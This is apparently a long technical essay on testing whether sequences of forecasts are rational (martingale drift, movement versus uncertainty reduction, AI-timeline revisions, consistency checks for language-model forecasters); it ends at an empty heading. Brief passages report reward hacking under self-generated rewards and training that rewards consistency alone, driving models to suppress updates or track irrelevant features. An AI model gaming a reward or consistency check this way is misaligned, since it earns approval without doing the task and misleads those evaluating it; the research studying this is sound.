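Computer forecasts can fail in the other direction. The baseball website FanGraphs estimates each team's chance of winning after every play, using the results of past games in similar situations. Across 11,753 games from 2006 to 2010, the ratio was 0.93, possibly because such an algorithm doesn't take into account how a game reached its current state. If teams that lead 2–0 always win, but teams that lead 2–1 win 75% of the time, the forecast will fall from 100% to 75% when the other side scores. The forecasts are still well calibrated, because each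 one matches how often teams win from that situation.

Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came closest to equality. The ratio was 1.046 across 286,257 sporting events with more than seven million transactions. It fell to 1.012 after Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades, although it was still 1.16 for American football. Treating a price as a belief requires some extra assumptions about traders, so this also tests those assumptions.

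The tournament forecasters moved too much, while the economic forecasters Nordhaus studied moved too slowly. This may be because people's errors depend on the strength of the evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people infer too much from weak signals and too little from strong ones in all the settings they studied, which included experiments, betting markets and financial markets. A tournament in which most days bring only minor news would then produce excess movement, and a sudden economic shock would produce momentum. If so, a forecaster's ratio on one kind of question may not carry over to another.

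*How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) reports a much higher ratio. It uses a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey in which people gave the probability that their best job offer in the next four months would fall in each of six pay ranges. For 2,456 people who answered at least twice between 2015 and 2019, movement summed over the six ranges averaged 0.936, and uncertainty reduction averaged 0.181. Movement was 518% of uncertainty reduction. The ratio was just as high for people looking for work as for those who were not. Much of the movement came from people who gave a pay range no chance in one survey and a substantial chance in the next. This happened in 22% to 37% of cases, depending on the threshold for "substantial".

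The wage figure is harder to interpret than the tournament figure because each survey asked about a new four-month period, so successive beliefs concern different events. Movement should equal uncertainty reduction only if the range of offers open to each person stayed the same. Brown and Chan found no significant change in average offers, but they could check this only for the 282 people who reported offers in at least two surveys.

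### Errors in the reported beliefs

Random errors in how people report their beliefs look like overreaction. Suppose the correct vaccine forecaster reports 0.40 or 0.20 at random instead of 0.30, and then reports 0.60 or 0.10 accurately. Expected movement rises from 0.06 to 0.07. The average starting uncertainty falls from 0.21 to 0.20, so the reduction is only 0.05. The ratio is 1.4, although the forecaster's beliefs are correct throughout.

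In general, an error with variance σ² in the first report adds 2σ² to the excess of movement over uncertainty reduction. An error in the last report adds nothing to the excess, because it raises both quantities by the same amount. In a long series, every noisy report except the last adds its own amount to the excess.

The same errors bias the regressions. If a report is too high by chance, the revision leading up to it is too large and the next revision is too small. If each of the correct forecaster's first three reports were off by 0.10 in a random direction, Nordhaus's regression would have a slope of about −0.13 where the true slope is zero. The momentum that Nordhaus found is a positive slope, so random error cannot explain it. Random error also biases a regression of revisions on the first belief.

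The remedy is to calculate how much noise would be needed to produce a result. Augenblick and Rabin calculated that the tournament's ratio of 1.20 would require reports of a 50% belief to have a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, which they consider implausible. For the wage survey, Brown and Chan found that people would have to misplace a total of 116 percentage points among the six pay ranges in their first answer. Neither calculation rules out noise as part of the explanation. If a person's actual beliefs fluctuate at random, and not just their reports, the excess movement is a real fault.

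A mistaken starting belief can also produce excess movement, even when people update correctly. Brown and Chan give the example of an event with a true probability of 0.5, to which people assign 0.7 before learning the answer. Average movement is 0.29, which exceeds the uncertainty reduction of 0.21. The forecaster who gives the vaccine 0.60 fails the movement test for the same reason. This forecaster's ratio of 1.29 shows that there is an error somewhere, but it doesn't show that the forecaster misread the trial.

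### Questions that share one history

These tests use averages, so they need many independent revisions. A hundred forecasters who all hold the correct vaccine forecast of 0.30 will all drop to 0.10 if the trial fails, which has a 60% chance of happening. A tester who counted them as a hundred independent cases would then find an average drop of 0.20 with no variation, and would wrongly conclude with great confidence that the forecasters had been too optimistic.

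Partial dependence between revisions weakens a test nearly as much as complete dependence. If each pair of revisions has a correlation of 0.5, the average of a hundred revisions is about as reliable as the average of two independent ones. Augenblick and Rabin allowed for correlation between forecasts of the same event and between forecasts by the same person, but their adjustment doesn't cover a shock that affects many events at once, such as a pandemic.

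A single event provides few forecast revisions, so testers often combine revisions across events. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) examined this approach to Nordhaus's test. Combining events helps only if their forecasts respond to different news. This also limits tests of language models, because the thousands of forecasts a tester can collect in a day all react to the same few months of events.

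Even with independent questions, a test based on many small revisions can mislead. On the deadline questions in the previous section, about 60% of correct forecasts fall steadily to zero. These forecasts move little compared with the uncertainty they lose. The minority that jump to 1 make up the difference, so a sample with too few jumps would make a correct forecaster look biased. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin suggest using the test only when total movement is at least 3. Questions like the vaccine trial average 0.06 each, so reaching 3 would take about 50 independent ones.

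A single series can still be suspicious if it moves too much. For a correct forecaster who starts at 0.5 and continues until the outcome is known, the chance of total movement above 5 is at most 5%, because a higher chance would raise the expected movement above 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin prove that the 5% limit still holds with the cutoff lowered to about 2.07. There is no corresponding test for too little movement, because a correct forecast that starts at 0.5 can rise to 1 in tiny steps half the time, with total movement close to zero.

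### Revisions of AI timelines

Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability have only one history to test. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, regularly publishes updated forecasts. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the new model assumed smaller speedups to AI research before that point. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved its authors' median dates for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks about 1.5 years earlier. In August, the group reported slightly shorter timelines again. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), published in November, its authors now expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027.

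Three revisions in a row have therefore brought the dates closer. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), agrees with their direction but thinks many of the people who revised their forecasts that month were late: "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago." He is accusing them of momentum, the fault Nordhaus found in economic forecasts.

The run of three revisions in the same direction is weak evidence for it. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would agree one time in four. A correct forecast also need not be equally likely to rise and fall, as the deadline questions showed. The run also depends on where one starts counting, because the December revision went the other way. The group subtitled its April update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

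The published dates are also hard to test because a median date need not be a martingale. If an event has a 5% chance of happening each year, the median is always about 14 years away, so it moves a year later after each year without the event. The size of a revision is hard to judge too. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a correct forecaster can be very likely to produce any given sequence of expected values, however volatile, if the possible outcomes are spread widely enough. A tester would do better to track the probability of a fixed claim, such as that a certain kind of AI will exist before 2028.

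Suppose a group's probability for such a claim goes from 0.20 to 0.30, 0.45 and 0.65. Each revision is upward and larger than the last, but total movement (the sum of the squared changes) is only 0.07, far below any level that would count against a single series. A correct forecast that starts at 0.20 can have up to a 31% chance of reaching 0.65, because that chance multiplied by 0.65 cannot exceed 0.20. If the group had started at 0.02, the chance would be at most 3%, and the same rise to 0.65 would be strong evidence against its first forecast. A single history can therefore discredit a confident forecast but provides little evidence about a moderate one.

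Adding more forecasters hardly helps these tests. Mowshowitz describes many people reconsidering their timelines in response to one report from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, so their revisions are mostly repeated observations of the same news.

In an online discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, a comment on behalf of the forecasters lists findings that would change their minds. One is a clear sign that the length of coding tasks AI can complete is growing faster than exponentially, which would make their timelines much shorter. If they also gave the probability of that finding and their forecast without it, anyone could check whether these numbers are consistent with their present forecast, without having to rerun history.

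Mowshowitz argues that people could have known earlier, since the leading AI companies had already described the pace of their own research, and asks why anyone needed METR to confirm it. The best evidence that forecasters were slow to use what they knew would be predictions made in advance. For example, someone might have written in August that the next update would bring the dates forward, and also had a record of correctly predicting such revisions on unrelated subjects.

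## What an unbiased sequence of beliefs leaves undetermined

Predictable drift in a series of forecasts is a sign of a problem, but the absence of drift is much weaker evidence that the forecasts are good. For example, a forecaster who never changes their mind shows no drift, even if their forecasts are poor.

Suppose this forecaster gives the vaccine a probability of 0.60 today and repeats 0.60 every year, whatever happens. Every revision is zero, so nothing can predict the revisions. Movement and uncertainty reduction are also both zero, so they satisfy the equality that Augenblick and Rabin test. The same would be true of someone who always said 0.30 or 0.99. The equality holds for any source of evidence, including one that carries no information, and this forecaster behaves just as a correct one would if no relevant news ever arrived. A clinical trial is obviously relevant to a vaccine's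 future, but a tester knows this from medicine and could not have learned it from the forecasts.

### Wrong forecasters without drift

A forecaster can also pass the tests while responding to all the news. The reversed forecaster correctly gives the trial a 0.4 chance of success but has the two conditional forecasts the wrong way round, with 0.1 after a success and 0.6 after a failure. Today's forecast is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.40. When the trial result arrives, the forecast falls by 0.30 with probability 0.4 and rises by 0.20 with probability 0.6. The average change is zero both by the forecaster's own probabilities and by the real frequencies, because the forecaster is right about the trial's chances. Expected movement is 0.06, which equals the average fall in uncertainty, from 0.24 to 0.18.

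Scoring the early question does not reveal the problem either, because the reversed forecaster's expected Brier score on the trial is 0.24, the best anyone can achieve before the results are in. The error shows up only when the final outcome is scored. After a success, this forecaster gives 0.1 to an event with a 0.6 chance, for an expected score of 0.49. After a failure, they give 0.6 to an event with a 0.1 chance, for an expected score of 0.34. The weighted average is 0.40, compared with 0.15 for the correct forecaster.

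Today's forecast of 0.40 is only slightly wrong, with an expected score of 0.22 against the correct forecaster's 0.21. Learning the trial result makes the reversed forecaster's score much worse, although they expect it to improve to 0.18.

The table adds two more forecasters. One starts from the correct 0.30 but still updates in the wrong direction on the trial result. The other confuses the long-range question with the early one, and becomes certain of the answer as soon as the trial result is known.

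| Forecaster | Today | After success | After failure | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Brier score after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Never moves | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Reversed | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Reversed, correct today | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Treats the trial as the outcome | 0.40 | 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

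None of these forecasts drifts. Requiring forecasts to become more certain over time would not help, because the forecaster in the last row becomes completely certain within a year. Each score in the final column is 0.15 plus the average squared distance between that forecaster's year-one forecast and the correct one. Tests of drift and movement give no information about that distance.

### The general result

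These examples are all cases of one theorem. Let X be all the evidence that will have arrived by some early date, and let f(X) be any function of it with values between 0 and 1. Suppose that at each date t up to then the forecaster reports qₜ = E[f(X) | Iₜ], the expected value of f(X) given what they know. Then

E[qₜ₊₁ | Iₜ] = E[ E[f(X) | Iₜ₊₁] | Iₜ ] = E[f(X) | Iₜ] = qₜ.

This is the earlier proof of the martingale property with f(X) in place of the final outcome Y. Y no longer appears, so f(X) can have any relation to Y, or none. For the reversed forecaster, f(X) is 0.1 if the trial succeeds and 0.6 if it fails. For the forecaster who never updates, f(X) is a constant. f(X) could also depend on a coin toss. Someone who said 0.30 before the toss, 0.60 after heads and 0 after tails would have no drift.

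*Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) states the general result, for estimates of medical risk, that successive expectations of any quantity with a finite average form a martingale. If the quantity lies between 0 and 1, the estimates also converge as evidence accumulates. A forecaster's beliefs may therefore settle down over the years and still be wrong.

The converse also holds. If a series of forecasts has no drift, each forecast equals the expected value of the final one, which can serve as f(X) because it is a function of the early evidence. The martingale property therefore holds exactly when the forecaster has been predicting their own final forecast without bias. It does not establish that the final forecast has anything to do with vaccines.

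In the vaccine example, the forecaster chooses three numbers (today's forecast and the two conditional forecasts), and the martingale property imposes one equation on them. More early questions leave the forecaster more freedom. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and the forecaster can assign any probability of a final yes to each one. The martingale property then determines only the forecasts made before all ten questions resolve.

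### What Bayesian updating implies about data

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) reaches a similar conclusion in economics. It calls a set of possible later beliefs, each with a probability, "Bayes plausible" if their weighted average equals today's belief. It shows that for any such set, some source of evidence would lead a person who updates correctly to those beliefs with those probabilities. The proof constructs the source by specifying how often each finding occurs among cases with a given outcome. This frequency is the finding's overall probability times the probability of the outcome after the finding, divided by today's probability of the outcome.

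For the reversed forecaster, this gives a success rate of 0.4 × 0.1/0.4 = 10% among cases that end in a yes, and 0.4 × 0.9/0.6 = 60% among cases that end in a no. The real figures are 80% and about 23%. If the rates were 10% and 60%, and 40% of such vaccines came into general use, every forecast this forecaster made would be correct. This could happen if the trial were testing a rival's vaccine, whose success would make this one less likely to come into general use. The reversed forecaster's forecasts are coherent, so a tester who sees only the forecasts cannot tell that they describe a different world from ours.

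Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example shows that even correct beliefs without drift can come from evidence that someone chose for its effect. A judge thinks a defendant has a 0.3 chance of being guilty and will convict at 0.5 or above. The prosecutor must report all findings honestly but may choose which investigation to run. The investigation that produces the most convictions always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so three times in seven when the defendant is innocent. It therefore points to guilt 60% of the time, which raises the judge's belief to exactly 0.5. Otherwise the belief falls to zero. The judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty. The judge's average belief is still 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.30, so there is no drift.

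This argument assumes that the forecaster knows how often each finding occurs. Without that assumption, even severe drift is compatible with Bayesian updating. Suppose a forecaster starts at 0.30, then moves to 0.90 if a trial succeeds and to 0.50 if it fails. The forecast rises either way, but the forecaster may also have considered a third result, in which the organisers stop the trial early because of side effects and the forecast drops to zero. If they gave success a probability of 2/11, failure 3/11 and an early stop 6/11, their expected forecast was exactly 0.30. If such trials never stop early, the forecaster was badly wrong about how trials end but still updated correctly on the result.

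The same construction works in general. Let p be the first forecast and m the real average of the later ones. If m is above p, suppose the forecaster assigns each finding p/m times its real probability, and assigns the remaining probability to a finding that never occurs and would lower the forecast to 0. The forecaster's expected later belief is then (p/m) × m = p. If m is below p, the finding that never occurs would instead raise the forecast to 1, and the probabilities are adjusted similarly. The construction fails only if the forecaster starts at 0 or 1 and later moves away, because no evidence can move a Bayesian from either probability.

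The martingale property therefore characterises Bayesian updating only for forecasters who know how often each kind of evidence arrives. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) present a measure of drift for language models and describe the property as the defining characteristic of Bayesian rationality, without adding that condition. A model that fails their test may be updating badly, or updating correctly from false expectations about the evidence.

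A tester can rule out the missing finding with the coherence check described earlier, by asking for all of these probabilities before the trial results come out. The reversed forecaster still passes, because they will state the same conditional forecasts before the results as they use afterward.

### Rewarding consistency alone

The wrong forecasters described so far passed the consistency test by accident. Training a system to be consistent rewards any change that helps it pass, including some that make its forecasts worse.

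One way is to suppress updates. The forecaster who starts from 0.60 and updates correctly on the trial lowers the forecast by about 0.10 on average. Suppose training penalises the square of this average change. Lowering the first forecast to 0.30 would remove the penalty, but making smaller revisions would also reduce it. Halving every revision cuts the drift to 0.05 and the penalty to a quarter. Eliminating revisions cuts the penalty to zero. The forecaster then passes the drift test by always saying 0.60, but learns nothing from the trial, and the expected Brier score after one year worsens from 0.19 to 0.30.

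Training can also keep the updates but make them consistent with something other than the truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, found this in contrast-consistent search, a method for extracting what a language model knows. The method trains a small classifier on the model's internal activity, without access to correct answers. It penalises the classifier unless the probabilities it gives to a statement and its negation add up to one and one of them is close to zero. The method's designers hoped that few features besides knowledge would satisfy both conditions.

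Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can reduce the classifier's penalty to zero. If h is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, the classifier can give each statement the probability h and its negation 1 − h. These probabilities add up to one, and one of them is always zero, so there is no penalty. The proof parallels the theorem about f(X), with an arbitrary feature in place of the truth.

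Farquhar and colleagues showed experimentally that this problem occurs in practice. They gave the method movie reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy fell to 50%, the level of chance, and many training runs instead learned to identify which word was present, with 100% accuracy. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, the method learned to predict what Alice thought. It had classified the reviews well on the original prompts, so consistency does not always lead to the wrong feature. They attribute these results to the method learning whichever feature is most prominent in the model's activity, which may or may not be the truth.

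Rewarding agreement creates a related problem. In one common method, a language model answers the same question several times and receives a reward for each answer that matches the majority. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) shows that this drives the model towards certainty in whichever answer was initially most probable. *Co-RL* (2026) works out the dynamics for two possible answers. A unanimous group doesn't change the model, because every answer gets the same reward. If the model samples three answers and the correct one has a probability of 0.4, there will be a two-to-one majority for the wrong answer 43% of the time and for the correct one 29% of the time. Training therefore lowers the probability of the correct answer, which makes the next wrong majority more likely. From an initial probability of 0.6, the same process would push it towards 1.

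The results of such training vary. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, note that long training on rewards derived from a model's own outputs can lead to reward hacking, in which the model earns rewards without getting better at the task, and to a collapse in performance. But they found that Qwen models with extensive earlier training in mathematics and science still improved in those subjects with these rewards, while models without that training did not. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), which sets out to explain why majority-vote rewards track rewards for verified answers, also lists failures in which training collapses or a wrong consensus displaces the correct answer. The *Co-RL* analysis helps to reconcile these results. Rewarding agreement reinforces the answers a model already tends to give, so it is useful when those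 answers are mostly right.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to the martingale test in *From Drift to Coherence*. They asked language models to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with each answer visible to the model when it gave the next. The probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. They then trained the models to make their early probabilities match their expected later ones, which greatly reduced the drift.

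Accuracy hardly changed after training. On a test of common sense, one Llama model scored 78% when asked directly before training, and 77% or 78% afterwards, depending on how many sample answers the prompt contained. Its Brier score improved on one of three tests. On the other two, it improved when the prompt contained five sample answers but worsened when it contained only one sample answer. Kim and colleagues state that their method stabilises a model's beliefs whether or not they are correct. Their procedure gives the model no new evidence, so it doesn't test how the model responds to news.

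### Assumptions that restore an answer

A defender of these tests can reply that the theorem assumes testers use no knowledge of the world, when they usually have some. The most useful knowledge to add is the final outcome. If the last entry in the series is the outcome, then f(X) must be Y, and a series has no drift at any stage only if each forecast is correct given the information the forecaster is using. The reversed forecaster now fails, because forecasts of 0.1 rise to 0.6 on average and forecasts of 0.6 fall to 0.1. About ten independent final outcomes would be enough to reveal this. A forecaster who always says 0.60 also fails, but one who always says 0.30 passes, because 0.30 is the correct forecast for someone who knows only the base rate.

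To avoid waiting, a tester needs an assumption that lets earlier observations stand in for the missing outcome, such as that the rules of the process do not change with time. In the earlier example, an event has a 5% chance of happening in each of ten years. A forecaster who accepts that the rate is constant and correctly gives 5% for the first year must give 40.1% for the whole decade to be coherent. First-year outcomes can therefore test the 5% forecast and, through coherence, the ten-year forecast. With 1,000 independent cases of the same kind, a year of observation would determine the ten-year probability to within about 9 percentage points.

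The ten-year probability depends heavily on the assumption that the yearly rate is constant. If the rate is instead 5% for five years and 10% for the next five, the probability is 0.543. The first year's data would look the same in both cases, and forecasters with either belief could pass every test of drift for five years. The assumption is credible when the tester understands the mechanism that produces the events, as with radioactive decay. It is also reasonable when past records cover several periods as long as the forecast and the rate was stable throughout, as it may be for failures of a standard machine part. It is much less credible when people can change the process in response to what they learn. Forecasts of AI progress are difficult because one of the main uncertainties is how much AI will speed up its own development.

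Another option is to assume that many questions share one structure. A tester might have records of how many older vaccines that succeeded in similar trials were in general use ten years later. If about 60% were, the reversed forecaster's figure of 0.1 is far too low for such vaccines as a group. This counts against the figure for the present vaccine only if that vaccine is comparable to the older ones.

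Statisticians call cases exchangeable if their order makes no difference to a forecaster's predictions. Kim and colleagues cite the result that exchangeable predictions behave as if the forecaster were learning about a fixed unknown quantity, which in this example is the share of successful trials that lead to general use. Suppose the reversed forecaster accepts that the cases are exchangeable, and holds the belief of 0.1 as firmly as if it rested on ten earlier cases, one of which ended in a yes. After the forecaster sees 40 older cases with 24 yeses, their conditional forecast should be (1 + 24)/(10 + 40) = 0.50. Learning from the older cases therefore corrects most of the error before the present vaccine's outcome is known.

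The older vaccines must have completed their trials at least nine years ago, so that the tester can use outcomes that are already known instead of waiting for new ones. This method works best when the trials, the regulators and the definition of general use have stayed much the same, and when the tester chose the group of cases before seeing how they turned out. A tester can check part of this by comparing decades. If the share of successes that led to general use was close to 60% in each of the last three decades, a similar share is reasonable to expect in the next. If it fell from 80% to 60% to 40%, the average of 60% is a poor guide. A technology without close precedents may have no suitable group, and the forecast then depends largely on which cases the tester counts as similar.

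## Consistency and accuracy in language models

More consistent language models might tend to be more accurate, even though a consistent forecaster can be badly wrong. If so, a tester could use consistency to choose between models years before their long-range forecasts resolve. Researchers have looked for this link in how models' beliefs drift and in how models answer related questions.

### Drift during reasoning

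Language models often write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, a practice known as chain-of-thought reasoning. He and colleagues tested whether these steps tend to reinforce the opinion a model starts with. A second model read the reasoning and rated, after each step, the probability that the answer was yes. The researchers then fitted the regression

change in belief = a + M × (belief before the change) + error.

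The slope M is their Martingale Score, which should be zero if beliefs have no predictable drift. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which they call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.04, two beliefs that start 0.50 apart move another 0.02 apart, on average, in one step.

The tests covered GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, two DeepSeek models and two Llama 4 models. The models answered forecasting questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, judged contested opinions from the online forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a paper, given its reviews. Each model did this with no special instructions, with an instruction to question its prior opinion, and with an instruction to argue only for that opinion. The combinations of model, question type and instruction gave 54 chain-of-thought settings, and the score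 was positive in 51 of them. The mean score was 0.037 for forecasting questions, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for contested opinions. Telling models to question their opinions made almost no difference overall.

Debate had a larger effect. When two copies of a model argued opposite sides of a forecasting question, 12 of the 18 scores were negative, and none differed significantly from zero.

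On forecasting questions, settings with Martingale Scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores. For chain-of-thought reasoning, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, the score for always answering 0.50, while a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score above 0.25. Even the least entrenched settings therefore forecast poorly, and the relationship may not hold among settings that forecast well. The link to accuracy did not appear for paper reviews, and He and colleagues suggest this is because acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as correct answers.

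The main weakness is the way beliefs were measured. The rating model, usually GPT-4o, was told to judge as an independent observer, so its ratings show how the reasoning affected a reader and may not match the tested model's own probabilities. The ratings correlated at 0.72 to 0.88 with those of two people and three other models, but this shows only that different readers react to an argument in similar ways. Suppose a model's answer is fixed before it writes anything, and each step adds an argument for that answer. A reader who takes every argument at face value will move steadily towards the answer, even though the model's own probabilities never changed.

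A positive score also does not show whether the belief before or after reasoning is wrong. A cautious model might start at 0.60 and 0.40 for two events whose real chances are 0.80 and 0.20. If its reasoning then reached the correct figures, that improvement would produce a positive slope. In these experiments, reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average, except when models were told to argue for one side.

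The most serious limitation for long-range forecasting is that the models received no new information. They were reconsidering what they already knew, whereas a forecaster predicting ten years ahead mostly needs to respond to events.

### Updates when data arrive

Models that receive new evidence at every step appear to make the opposite error. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a series of laboratory problems. In one, a model had to find the best combination of ingredients and conditions for a chemical reaction. In each of ten rounds, it chose a few experiments and then saw the results. A second model read its reasoning and estimated the probability that the first model assigned to each option being part of the best combination.

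Errors in such ratings can make a rational agent appear to overreact, with a negative slope and excess movement. Akke and colleagues corrected both tests for this. For the slope, they related each change in belief to the belief one step earlier than usual, because the error in that earlier rating plays no part in the change. The corrected score is

Cov(bₜ₊₁ − bₜ, bₜ₋₁) / Cov(bₜ, bₜ₋₁),

where bₜ is the rated belief at step t and Cov is the covariance.

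For belief movement, they estimated the variance of the rating errors from pairs of successive changes. Each pair shares one rating error, which raises one change and lowers the other, so if the true changes are uncorrelated, the average product of successive changes is minus the variance of the errors. They subtracted twice this variance from the movement at each step. On a simulated agent that updated perfectly but had noisy ratings, the slope was −0.035 without the correction and 0.002 with it, indistinguishable from zero.

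After these corrections, the models still overreacted on all six datasets in the analysis, whether or not the prompt revealed the chemistry. Their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first results as after later ones. The correction for movement may understate the overreaction, because an agent that really overreacts and then backtracks also produces successive changes in opposite directions. Both corrections assume that rating errors at different steps are independent, which would be false if the rating model misread an option the same way every time. However, beliefs inferred from the experiments the models chose gave similar results.

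Rating noise is unlikely to explain the entrenchment He and colleagues found, because independent errors push the slope down and their scores were positive. Akke and colleagues suggest that models entrench when they reason without new data and overreact when data arrive. A long-range forecaster has to reason without new data and also respond to it when it arrives, so a score from one setting is weak evidence of how a model behaves in the other.

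Neither test measures how far a belief is from the correct one. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) measures this directly by comparing language models with a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly to the same experimental results. The models' probabilities were far from the program's after only a few experiments. In a protein identification task, recent models that answered without extended reasoning often picked the most probable candidate but gave it too much or too little probability. Models that could reason at length set up the calculation correctly but made numerical errors. This comparison requires knowing how often each result occurs under each hypothesis, which nobody knows for the next ten years of news.

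### Checks on related questions

A tester can check a model's forecasts for consistency, without rating its reasoning, by asking for its probabilities on several related questions on the same day. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) presents ten such checks. Its expected-evidence check applies the martingale condition at a single date, so today's forecast must equal the average of the conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each condition.

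Real models rarely pass such checks exactly, so Paleka and colleagues measure each violation by the profit it offers a trader. The model's forecasts serve as the opening prices in a market. A trader who moves the price of a claim from p to p′ earns log(p′/p) if the claim is true and log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it is false. The violation is the largest profit the trader can guarantee whatever happens. If the model gives a claim probability a and its negation probability b, this profit is

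−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

Suppose a model gives a 0.30 chance that the vaccine will be in general use in ten years and a 0.60 chance that it will not. If these forecasts were market prices, a trader could move them to about 0.35 and 0.65 and earn about 0.011 whatever happens. This guaranteed profit is the size of the violation, and Paleka and colleagues count 0.01 or more as a failure. The same error in the sum can give a larger violation when forecasts are near 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60 add up to 1.10 and give a violation of 0.010, while forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.90 and give one of 0.057.

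They compared these violations with accuracy for up to 14 forecasters based on models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The questions came from forecasting sites and news articles, and all had resolved. They used a second, "frequentist" measure, which compares each violation with the random error expected from a forecaster that estimates probabilities by sampling. The table gives correlations between the average violation and the Brier score, so a positive number means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

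| Check | Site questions, arbitrage | Site questions, frequentist | News questions, arbitrage | News questions, frequentist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Negation | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The conditional-probability check did best. It requires that the probability of two events both happening equal the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. In the vaccine example, the consistent probability of a successful trial followed by general use is 0.24. A model that gave 0.35 instead would have a violation of about 0.015.

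The expected-evidence check is the test closest to the martingale property, but it predicted accuracy only weakly in three of the four columns. This may be because a model can pass it by ignoring the condition, just as a forecaster who never updates shows no drift. In one published example, the long-range question is whether the space industry's annual revenue will exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and the early question is whether the Democratic Party will win the House of Representatives in 2026. Ignoring the condition is nearly correct in this example, so the check has little to detect.

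The combined correlations are also uncertain. With 12 forecasters, a correlation of 0.49 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.8, and several of the forecasters used the same underlying model. General ability probably explains part of the link between consistency and accuracy. The error rate on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 on the site questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The correlations for the combined arbitrage measure were only slightly higher, at 0.62 and 0.49.

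For longer horizons, Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Testers can already compare models' consistency on these checks, but cannot yet see whether the more consistent models will be more accurate. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that after a small model was trained on forecasting with reinforcement learning, its arbitrage violations on these checks fell by 15% and its frequentist violations by 4%, although its consistency on negation got worse. Training a model to forecast can apparently make it somewhat more consistent, but this does not show that making a model more consistent would improve its forecasts.

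Simple logical checks are also becoming less useful for comparing models. According to *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models already do very well on two of them. One requires a model to give bitcoin no higher a chance of exceeding $220,000 than of exceeding $200,000.

### Inconsistencies that break no rule

FutureSearch looks for inconsistencies that violate common sense without violating the laws of probability. For example, an agent might give an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. Together, these forecasts imply that if Russia invades such a country, there is a seven in eight chance that Austria will be among its targets. A reviewing model searches an agent's forecasts for such problems and revises them. FutureSearch measures inconsistency by how far this review moves the forecasts, in average percentage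 points per question.

Across the nine agents and 1,430 questions mentioned earlier, consistency and accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.85. The most consistent agent, which used Claude Opus 5, needed 0.96 points of revision per question and was also the most accurate. The least consistent, which used Claude Sonnet 5, needed 2.04 points and was the least accurate. Consistency separated 26 pairs of agents, compared with 22 for Brier scores.

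The revisions also improved every agent's average Brier score, and the gains were statistically significant for four agents. Less consistent agents generally gained more. The largest gain was 0.0031, which is small in absolute terms but similar to the gap between the second- and fourth-place agents.

FutureSearch sells forecasts and was evaluating its own method, so an independent replication would be valuable. The correlation is also based on only nine agents, some of them variants of one another, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.97. Claude Opus 5 has a stated training cutoff of May 2026, close to the dates of the questions, although tests for leaked knowledge found none. The questions resolved within weeks or months, so these results can't show whether the measure would work equally well over 30 years, as FutureSearch argues it should.

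The measure also depends on the reviewing model's knowledge as well as the agent's consistency. Recognizing that Austria is an unlikely target requires some knowledge of European politics. The size of the revisions therefore partly reflects how far the agent's forecasts are from a second forecaster's opinion. If the second forecaster is good, that distance will tend to be smaller for accurate agents, even if all the agents are equally consistent. Similarly, the forecasts may have improved after revision because the reviewer used the agent's own forecasts to correct one another, or because it added knowledge of its own.

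### Rewarding consistency

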